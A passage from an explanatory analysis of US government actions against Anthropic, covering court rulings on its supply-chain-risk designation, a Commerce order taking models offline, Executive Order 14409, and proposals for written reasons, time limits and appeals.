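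Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on Legion's claims. American judges normally dismiss a case when there is no longer an order to set aside. They make exceptions for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to recur, and 18 days is very little time to litigate a case. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements later, but Legion would still have to show that it was likely to suffer the same harm again. An agency can therefore issue a severe order, get what it wants and withdraw the order before a judge considers it.

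### The supply-chain cases

Anthropic was already in court over another government decision, in a dispute where the judges could examine the evidence. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the company refused to drop those prohibitions. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits.

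In the California case, the court applied the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge wrote in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 27 August, that "the record is slim". The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models the government had installed. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

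The judge also compared the designation with the department's other dealings with Anthropic. The department had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security days before the designation, and his department was still negotiating a contract with it immediately afterwards. The judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, and did not need to know how a language model works to find the designation arbitrary and capricious, contrary to the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for criticism.

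A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. The two rulings largely concern the same events, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statutes set different tests. The statute in the California case requires a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The statute in the D.C. case covers any person who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts, whatever the motive. Evidence that Anthropic trained Claude to refuse such tasks therefore supports a designation only under the second statute.

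The courts disagree about motive. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, whereas the D.C. Circuit saw only a failed contract negotiation. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the department could act before hearing Anthropic in full and could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes.

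According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a different outcome is more likely than usual if the full court rehears the case. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the government can enforce the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, but not the other designation.

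Even in the court case that Anthropic lost, Hegseth had to find in writing that there was a significant risk and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and judges reviewed both findings. Lutnick did not have to make either finding for his order, which affected far more people.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the order took the models offline, the administration announced a gentler approach. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. It also directed agencies to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, with a deadline in August, and to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

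Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, has sued for disclosure of the resulting framework, which was still unpublished in October. Without the text, a developer can't know what result would count as a failure, and a reviewer can't check whether the government applied the same test to two competitors.

The June order also makes the scheme look less voluntary. At the House hearing, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that ignore the executive order, S&P Global reports. On 26 June another developer released its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request and called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown. A person familiar with the order against Anthropic told Axios it was "a de-facto licensing regime".

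Anthropic responded by promising the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. By September, Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked" in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He may have meant that Anthropic had made Fable 5 safer, or only that it had become more cooperative, which would not address the security concern behind the order.

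### Written reasons, time limits and appeals

Several critics of the order want the government to keep the power to block a model but use it under clearer rules. Just Security's analysis recommends that Commerce publicly explain the threat, what steps would remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical thresholds that concern the government. Two days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure. Kessler, by contrast, told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

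He has a point if the rules would delay an emergency order, but Commerce can give its reasons afterwards. Even in ruling for the government, the D.C. Circuit assumed that a company would get some process after the urgent step. Congress could let Commerce suspend a model immediately and give it three days to send the developer written reasons, with a classified annex if necessary. The order could expire after 21 days unless Commerce made new findings, since 18 days were enough in June to review Amazon's report, train a new classifier and test it. The developer could appeal to a court that reads the secret evidence in private, as the supply-chain statute behind the D.C. case already allows.

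Under such a law, Lutnick could still have ordered both models offline that Friday evening. But his department would have had to tell Anthropic by Monday whether Amazon's technique produced anything that weaker models couldn't, and why Mythos 5 had to go offline too.
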